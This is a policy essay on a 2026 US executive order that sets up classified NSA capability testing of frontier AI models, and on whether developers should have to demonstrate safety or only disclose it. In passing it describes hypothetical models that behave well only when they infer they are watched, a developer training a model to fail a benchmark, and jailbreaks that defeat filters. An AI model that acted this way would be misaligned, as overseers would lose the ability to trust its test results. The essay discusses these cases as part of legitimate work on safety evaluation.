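The trigger is therefore a capability test, unlike the computation thresholds in the EU and the states. Hacking tests can saturate too, and outsiders can't tell whether this one has. The order also doesn't specify what the NSA should do when its benchmark can't show whether a model is dangerous. The director could treat a doubtful model as covered, but the order doesn't require it.

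The order's 30-day window for government access ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, although people often describe it as ending at public release. The release to partners may come earlier. If a developer planned to release a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, government access could start on 1 September, two months before the public release.

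The order allows a maximum of 30 days for early government access but sets no minimum, so a developer could offer a week and still be taking part. The full 30 days contain about 21 working days, just over the 20 that the EU Code suggests for most evaluations.

### What happens to a model found dangerous

Designating a model as a covered frontier model does not oblige its developer to add safeguards, show that they work or delay release. The order lists protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, but these apply to the government's access. The order sets no requirements for the developer's filters or account checks.

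A developer would not breach the order by releasing a new model the day after the NSA told it that the model was far above the threshold, even if the developer knew that its filter missed one in five harmful requests. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it creates no penalty for a developer whose safeguards those people bypassed.

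Designation gives defenders time to prepare. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and it encourages access to covered models for operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities. A few weeks' warning could help these operators a good deal, but it would not show how well the developer's safeguards will hold once the model is on sale.

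Participation is voluntary, but a developer cannot veto the designation of its model, and the order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense (2026), objects that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". But the NSA needs a copy of a model to test it, so a developer that stays out of the programme can largely avoid designation until launch, when the agency can test the public version like any other user.

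### Why some accounts get the date and the duty wrong

Some accounts date the order to May because Trump had planned to sign it then. He called off the ceremony at the last minute, telling reporters "I didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that technology leaders had already assembled at the White House.

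The review is not mandatory. Under Section 3(c), the section cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the withdrawn draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. BGR found only one other notable difference in the signed version, which calls for consulting the Secretary of Commerce instead of going directly to the director of the standards institute, NIST. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) likewise describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May.

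### Mythos and the struggle over who tests

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company held back because of its hacking abilities. By late April the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had access to the model, but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA helps defend civilian networks, so it had an obvious need for early warning.

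The House Republican Policy Committee's summary of the order describes the danger as models that can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex operations "with minimal human input". This description is close to OpenAI's Critical threshold, which GPT-6 Astra meets. Whether Astra is a covered frontier model depends on a threshold that is not public.

Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should do the testing. The signed order gives the NSA's director the decision and the Commerce Department a consulting role, and it doesn't name CAISI.

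A drug company must give the regulator evidence that its product is safe and effective, then wait for permission to sell it. The order requires neither, so drug approval is a poor comparison. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, nevertheless links to an argument that the White House's approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI", and complains that the public will not learn the criteria or the reasoning behind the results. The complaint about secrecy is sound even though the government has no formal veto.

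### A framework that only participants can read

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official said. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies at a staff-level meeting. The White House had no plan to publish it, three sources told Axios for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

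The order neither requires publication of the framework nor classifies it. The White House official answered, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed the resulting uncertainties in *The Many Open Questions*.

| Detail | What outsiders can find out |
|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | Nothing, because the order makes the process classified |
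| Threshold for a covered model | Nothing, because it is also classified, according to Axios |
| Rules of the framework | Only the outline in the order |
| Companies taking part | No official list |
| Trusted partners | No official list, and no answer on whether foreign governments qualify |

Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the tasks could train its model on them or train it to fail them, and the tasks might also help attackers. These reasons don't apply to the rules on how long the government may keep a model or who else may see it.

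It is fairly clear which companies have discussed the framework, but not which have joined. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and Axios reports that Nvidia staff took part. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participants (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Several of these companies already had testing agreements with CAISI, and Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). But an agreement with CAISI does not prove that a company has joined the NSA's programme.

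The order doesn't cover models with downloadable weights. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House told major developers this in August, on the same day that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, spoke of making American open-source AI the world's preferred choice. Once such a model is released, the NSA can download and test it without the developer's permission. But early access would arguably be more useful for these models than for those that stay on a company's servers, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

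Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies have read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups has asked the White House to publish the rules.

### Pressure from outside the order

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, while the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) states that the controls removed the models from public access altogether.

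OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 with restricted access on 26 June, at the government's request. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration agreed to the wider launch on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress, which is critical of the administration, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system and contradict the order. The claim about licensing is persuasive in practice, because a company that has watched the government restrict a competitor's model will find the next request hard to refuse. The claim that the steps contradict the order is weaker, because Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises and does not change the government's powers under export-control law.

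Even so, this falls far short of requiring developers to show that their safeguards work, since the government has published no standard that OpenAI had to meet. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

In June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeats the story and describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees. A letter published by the Office of Senator Budd that month discussed the reported instruction and linked it to the new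 classified benchmark.

The order doesn't call for such a pause. It classifies a process for measuring cyber capability, whereas CAISI also does unclassified work on biology, chemistry and safeguards. The pause also seems to have outlasted its stated purpose. The agencies finished the framework by 1 August, but CAISI was still not publishing its research in November.

Outsiders have lost a way to check developers' claims. As long as CAISI publishes nothing, the public learns about the government's findings mainly from the tested company.

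CAISI had published much less about the American models it saw before release than about DeepSeek's, so the loss is smaller than it might seem. For those American models, the pause mainly removes the chance of independent evidence.

### Self-policing and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of several companies signed a voluntary accord. The signatories included Elon Musk and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Each company is to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and have a board committee evaluate the auditor's reports.

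On paper, the accord comes closer to checking safeguards than the June order does, because an auditor would have to judge whether the controls work. But the companies made only a promise, which Trump called "morally binding". He expected them to be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Under the published steps, the audit reports go to the company's own board, not to the government or the public. The accord acknowledges that it may "make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

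Five days later Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as joint head and lists the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries among the members. The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The announcement gave it the job of studying and coordinating, but no power over releases.

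Trump's remarks give little idea of what he would accept. On the day of the accord he rejected calls for "guardrails" and promised never to "stifle" the technology. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the US far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Voluntary guardrails like the accord would be consistent with both November remarks, but a legal duty to prove that safeguards work would be hard to reconcile with the second.

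## Should developers have to demonstrate safety or only disclose?

Supporters of demonstration and supporters of disclosure disagree mostly about cases where thorough testing can't settle whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Supporters of demonstration would hold the model back until its developer had shown that the risk was acceptable, while supporters of disclosure would allow its release if the developer honestly reported the uncertainty.

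### The case for demonstration

In nuclear power, a company has to show that its design is safe enough before using it. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) argues for the same rule for the most capable AI systems, because a lack of clear evidence of danger is not enough. A regulator would set a maximum for each category of risk, and the developer would have to present evidence that its activities stay below it. The paper's illustrative maximums are a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major biological threat and a 1 in 10,000 chance of misinformation that threatens democratic institutions. It does not specify what period these figures cover, or whether they apply to each model or to all models combined.

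Wasil and colleagues also quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986. Earlier flights had returned with damaged seals, and Feynman wrote that avoiding catastrophe on those flights was "no guarantee" of avoiding it the next time. Similarly, a model that has been on sale for a year without contributing to an attack may still be able to contribute to one.

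A developer could offer evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about the company's security and emergency plans. One proposed test might use 100 models that behave identically, an unknown number of which follow instructions only when they infer that someone is watching. The developer would have to identify those by examining the internal workings of the models. A developer that could not do this would have little basis for claiming that good behaviour in tests will continue after release.

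The burden of proof matters only when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose companies build 100 models, and tests clearly show that 95 of them cannot do serious harm. Requiring developers to demonstrate safety, rather than only disclose, then affects at most five models. If the tests saturate and can clear only 40, the requirement could affect 60. Inconclusive evidence is now normal for leading models in biology and cybersecurity, so the argument for requiring demonstration has become stronger since 2024.

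A developer that can no longer point to failed capability tests has to persuade a reviewer in some other way. *Safety cases for frontier AI* recommends the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has four parts:

- an objective, such as keeping the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million;
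- a scope, which states the model, users and safeguards that the case covers;
- arguments that break the objective down into smaller claims;
- evidence for each of those claims.

The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. If the model is too capable for the developer to argue that it cannot cause harm, the developer can argue that control measures stop it from causing harm, that it reliably avoids causing harm, or that other AI systems have verified that it will not. Companies that rely on filters and account checks are in effect already making the first of these arguments.

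A safety case also shows which conclusions depend on which safeguards. If a new jailbreak defeats a filter, a reviewer can trace the claims that relied on the filter and see whether the overall conclusion still holds. Safety cases are more flexible than a list of required safeguards, which a legislature might choose badly and then struggle to update. The developer, who usually knows the system best, picks the methods and has to explain why they are enough. The EU Code's Model Report has much in common with a safety case, but a company does not need the AI Office to accept the report before releasing the model.

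### The case for disclosure

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, although he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting (Newsom, 2024). He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the system in a risky setting. He wanted rules that were based on evidence and could adapt as the technology changed.

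Most of this concerns which models a law should cover. A law could require developers to demonstrate safety and still cover small models that do well on biology tests. The commentator thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, adds that the bill would mainly have made developers write, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing, which is hard to reconcile with Newsom's insistence that "safety protocols must be adopted". This is a good point, but it omits the bill's most demanding part, the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

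Newsom asked a group of experts to study the question that month. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes current evaluation techniques as "nascent and ad hoc" and finds no common standards for measuring how much a model adds to a person's abilities. A legislature that set a pass mark would therefore be relying on tests that might not measure the right thing.

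Policymakers also face an "evidence dilemma", a term the report takes from an international scientific review. Measures adopted early may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting could leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in capability. Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that produce evidence, such as public reporting, legal protection for outside researchers and a system for reporting incidents. In a 2024 index, major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risk and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release.

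Companies already produce much of this information for their own use, so publishing it should cost them fairly little. Once it is public and outsiders have verified it, people can see which companies take more care. The report expresses the hope that this will start a "race to the top". California, New York and Illinois have largely taken this approach.

Benchmark saturation also strengthens the case against fixed standards. If a legislature had banned any model that beat the average human score on the virology test that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT agent, the ban would have covered GPT-4o, which came out more than a year before OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology. By now the ban would cover every leading model.

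Bommasani and colleagues support disclosure mainly as a first step, so that legislators know more when they decide what standards to set. They call transparency necessary but insufficient, and they do not oppose requiring developers to demonstrate safety. They take no position on any particular bill.

### Does anyone know how to demonstrate safety?

Supporters of a duty to demonstrate safety provide some of the best evidence against it. In *Taking control*, a set of proposals addressed to Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, Miotti (2025) proposes that developers above a computing threshold present affirmative evidence of safety before they build or release a model, but concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety".

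Wasil and colleagues also acknowledged in 2024 that they knew of no research into models' internal workings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and of few formal guarantees for leading models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* likewise acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of systems with significant dangerous capabilities.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a safeguard survives *n* independent trials without failing, the upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence, is roughly

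3/*n*.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. A company could send that many automated requests through a filter, but the results might not hold for attackers, who do not choose their requests at random. Testers also cannot measure the risk of a pandemic by running repeated trials. A claim that the risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000 therefore has to rest on a chain of estimates, only some of which testers can check directly.

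Developers can demonstrate narrower claims. One of Miotti's examples is evidence that jailbreaking a model would cost more than a set amount, such as $100,000. Testers can at least estimate that cost. Britain's AI Security Institute took more than seven hours to find the universal jailbreak, which would cost a little over $7,000 at a hypothetical rate of $1,000 an hour. To meet the $100,000 threshold at that rate, the safeguards would have had to withstand about 100 hours of attack. A test like this can't show what would happen if someone stole the weights, or whether a model behaves well only while people are testing it.

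*Safety cases for frontier AI* argues that regulators need not wait for better methods before asking for safety cases. Supporters of a duty to demonstrate safety hold that if nobody can write an adequate case for a sufficiently dangerous system, the developer should not deploy it. For some models, the duty would therefore amount to a ban on deployment of unknown length.

Miotti would go further and cap the computing power used for training at 10^24 operations, with an exception for a single international research institution. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, so every frontier model now on sale would exceed it. People who want developers to demonstrate safety, but don't want such a cap, need to explain what evidence would be enough for a model that companies can build today.

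### Can a regulator judge a safety case?

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and safety engineers have since learned how these go wrong. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company has already decided. They think current work on AI safety cases could have the same problem.

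Some critics of proposed AI safety cases object mainly that the argument starts too late. Most of these cases rely on testers having found nothing wrong with the finished model. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because the test planes did not crash. A fuller case would begin with choices such as what to leave out of the training data, and the developer would update it until the model was withdrawn. Starting earlier would also help the regulator, because one that first sees the argument at the end must either accept it or hold up a finished product on which the company has already spent a great deal.

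Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in existing sketches of AI safety cases. One sketch cites test results as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why those results would establish it. A busy official could easily miss such a gap in a long technical document.

Reviewers in other industries have more guidance. Carmakers can follow an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, while frontier AI has no equivalent. There is also no agreement on which hazards a safety case must cover. For example, if a model sometimes pursues the wrong goal, someone has to decide whether that always counts as a hazard or only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage.

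British safety law requires companies to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company may stop reducing it only when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this standard could help when even a tiny chance of an enormous catastrophe makes ordinary risk calculations unworkable. I doubt that it solves the problem, because a large enough catastrophe would make almost any precaution look proportionate, including never releasing the model.

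The AI safety researcher Greenblatt has a more basic objection, which is that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges several of these weaknesses. Review is subjective, so inadequate cases might sometimes pass, and officials can do companies favours. A regulator that relies on developers to explain their own safeguards may also develop less expertise of its own. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners consider them effective.

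A regulator with a few dozen specialists could probably check individual claims in a safety case by repeating some of the tests or trying to get past a filter. Judging whether those claims together show that the risk is acceptable would be much harder. To avoid approving a case because it reads well, the regulator could have a separate team argue against each one, and it could publish the reasons for its decisions.

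### Does disclosure change what companies do?

Bommasani and colleagues examine two industries that knew their products were dangerous and misled the public. Tobacco companies confirmed through their own research that smoking was harmful, but paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first US regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet that smoking may be hazardous. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative.

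The report concludes that governments need independent checks as well as disclosure. Some commenters on a draft objected that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco and oil companies, since they publish safety reports and arrange for outsiders to attack their models. This objection has some merit, since Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its biological filters that SB 53 probably did not require it to reveal.

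Disclosing a weak safeguard improves it only if someone reacts. A bank that uses a model to write software loses little if the model's biology filter is poor, because the harm would mostly fall on other people. Customers are therefore less likely to push developers to compete on preventing catastrophic risks than on fixing faults that affect the customers' own work.

Officials could react to what companies disclose, but SB 53 does not let them order better safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues discuss the danger of "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change. They recommend a concrete plan for analysing what companies disclose and basing decisions on it. SB 53 does not commit California to setting a standard for safeguards once it has the evidence.

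Companies may also fail to disclose. The report cites an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule may have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. Some evidence suggests that compliance is low even with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions. Employees can reveal what a company leaves out, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final New York law lacks the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

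### What delay and error cost

A demonstration regime is more likely to keep a safe and useful model off the market, and a disclosure regime is more likely to let a dangerous one out. If *D* is the cost of delaying a release and *H* is the damage from a successful attack, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of an attack by more than

*D*/*H*.

Suppose a three-month delay costs society $300 million in lost benefits. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to lower the chance of a cyberattack that would do $10 billion of damage by more than 3 percentage points. For a pandemic that would do $1 trillion of damage, the threshold is 0.03 points. These figures are invented, but a duty to demonstrate safety seems easier to justify for biological weapons than for most cybercrime, because a pandemic could do so much more damage. Delaying a model that is good at hacking also delays the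 defenders who would use it to repair their systems.

Mistakenly delaying a model is easier to undo than mistakenly releasing its weights, because a company can release a delayed model later but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. In a California State Senate press release after the veto of SB 1047, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, said that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly" and called the veto a dangerous gamble.

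Waiting for evidence before making rules can be expensive too. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Stern Review, a British study of climate change. It estimated that inaction could cost 5% of GDP a year, and perhaps as much as 20%, while reducing emissions would cost about 1%. Nobody has a comparably detailed estimate for AI, where the chance of a catastrophe is much harder to model.

The report also uses seat belts to argue that safety rules need not hold back a technology. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, the US required belts in new cars from 1968, and they have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. Seat belts are a rather favourable example because they do not limit where a car can go, whereas a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions can also block researchers with good reasons to ask them.

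### Designs in between

The mildest form of demonstration would require developers to submit safety cases but would not let the regulator penalise them or restrict a release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests this as an interim measure. Officials would gain experience reviewing the cases, and legislators could add powers later if the evidence showed serious risk. Developers would bear the cost of writing the cases, and the public would get no protection from a company that submitted a bad one and released its model anyway.

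Outside audits would add an independent check. In early December 2026, California legislators introduced the Assure Act, which would put independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). An auditor inside the company could follow a safety argument from the start, as Feakins and colleagues recommend. The costs are hard to judge because the initial reporting gave no estimate of them, as AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026) notes. The companies would also have to trust outsiders with valuable secrets.

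Someone also has to decide who is qualified to audit, and California has begun to do so with its new laws on AI auditors. Licensing could keep out auditors who approve whatever their clients show them. But if the requirements are too strict, there will be too few auditors, and established firms will be able to charge a great deal. A licence that is too easy to get will make poor audits look more reliable than they are.

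A law can also reserve its heaviest duties for the models that most need them. Bommasani and colleagues advise against selecting those models by training computation alone. They consider it a first filter that is easy to apply, because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but the results of risk tests, which come later, relate more closely to the danger. They also caution against thresholds based on a company's general characteristics, since small companies can build influential models. SB 53 nonetheless includes a revenue test.

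Combining the two kinds of threshold would suit models whose capabilities are in doubt. Every model above a computing threshold would undergo testing, and a developer that could not rule out a dangerous capability would then have to submit a safety case. Saturated tests would therefore no longer help a developer avoid that duty. A small model trained below the computing threshold could still escape unless the law also let officials designate models individually. This gap was one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047.

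Liability leaves the decision to the developer, who must pay if harm results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that a regulator could later use a safety case to assess whether a developer had been negligent. Bommasani and colleagues write that encouraging insurance might lead companies to give more weight to public safety. Insurers would have their own reasons to examine safeguards before setting a price.

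Liability works less well for catastrophes. A company worth $50 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay for at most 5% of it, so it would have too little reason to prevent it. Courts are also slow. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, but American states did not reach their main settlement with the tobacco companies until 1998.

Other proposals would let officials intervene. Under the Assure Act, the state could halt a model's training in an emergency. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft US Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and allow the government to block unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws, so the public could end up with less protection than before if Congress weakened the blocking power during negotiations. Under either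 proposal, officials would need evidence early enough to act on it, which safety cases or auditors inside the companies could provide.

### What evidence would move each side

Researchers could test whether regulators can judge safety cases by planting serious flaws in realistic cases, such as a test that does not support the conclusion drawn from it, and counting how many the reviewers find. If good reviewers missed most of the flaws, supporters of demonstration should put less weight on written arguments and more on direct testing by the government. They should also worry if safeguards that had passed review regularly failed much sooner than the developers had predicted.

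The case for disclosure depends partly on what companies do after they publish weaknesses. If they usually fix the weaknesses within weeks without being ordered to, disclosure may achieve much of what a standard would. If the same weaknesses appear in report after report, more disclosure is unlikely to help. The case for requiring developers to demonstrate safety would weaken if new tests could again show that leading models lack dangerous capabilities, because fewer models would be in doubt.

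Newsom has already changed his position somewhat. In 2024 he asked for rules based on empirical evidence, and after the hacking incidents of 2026 his office recommended baseline safety standards and independent testing.
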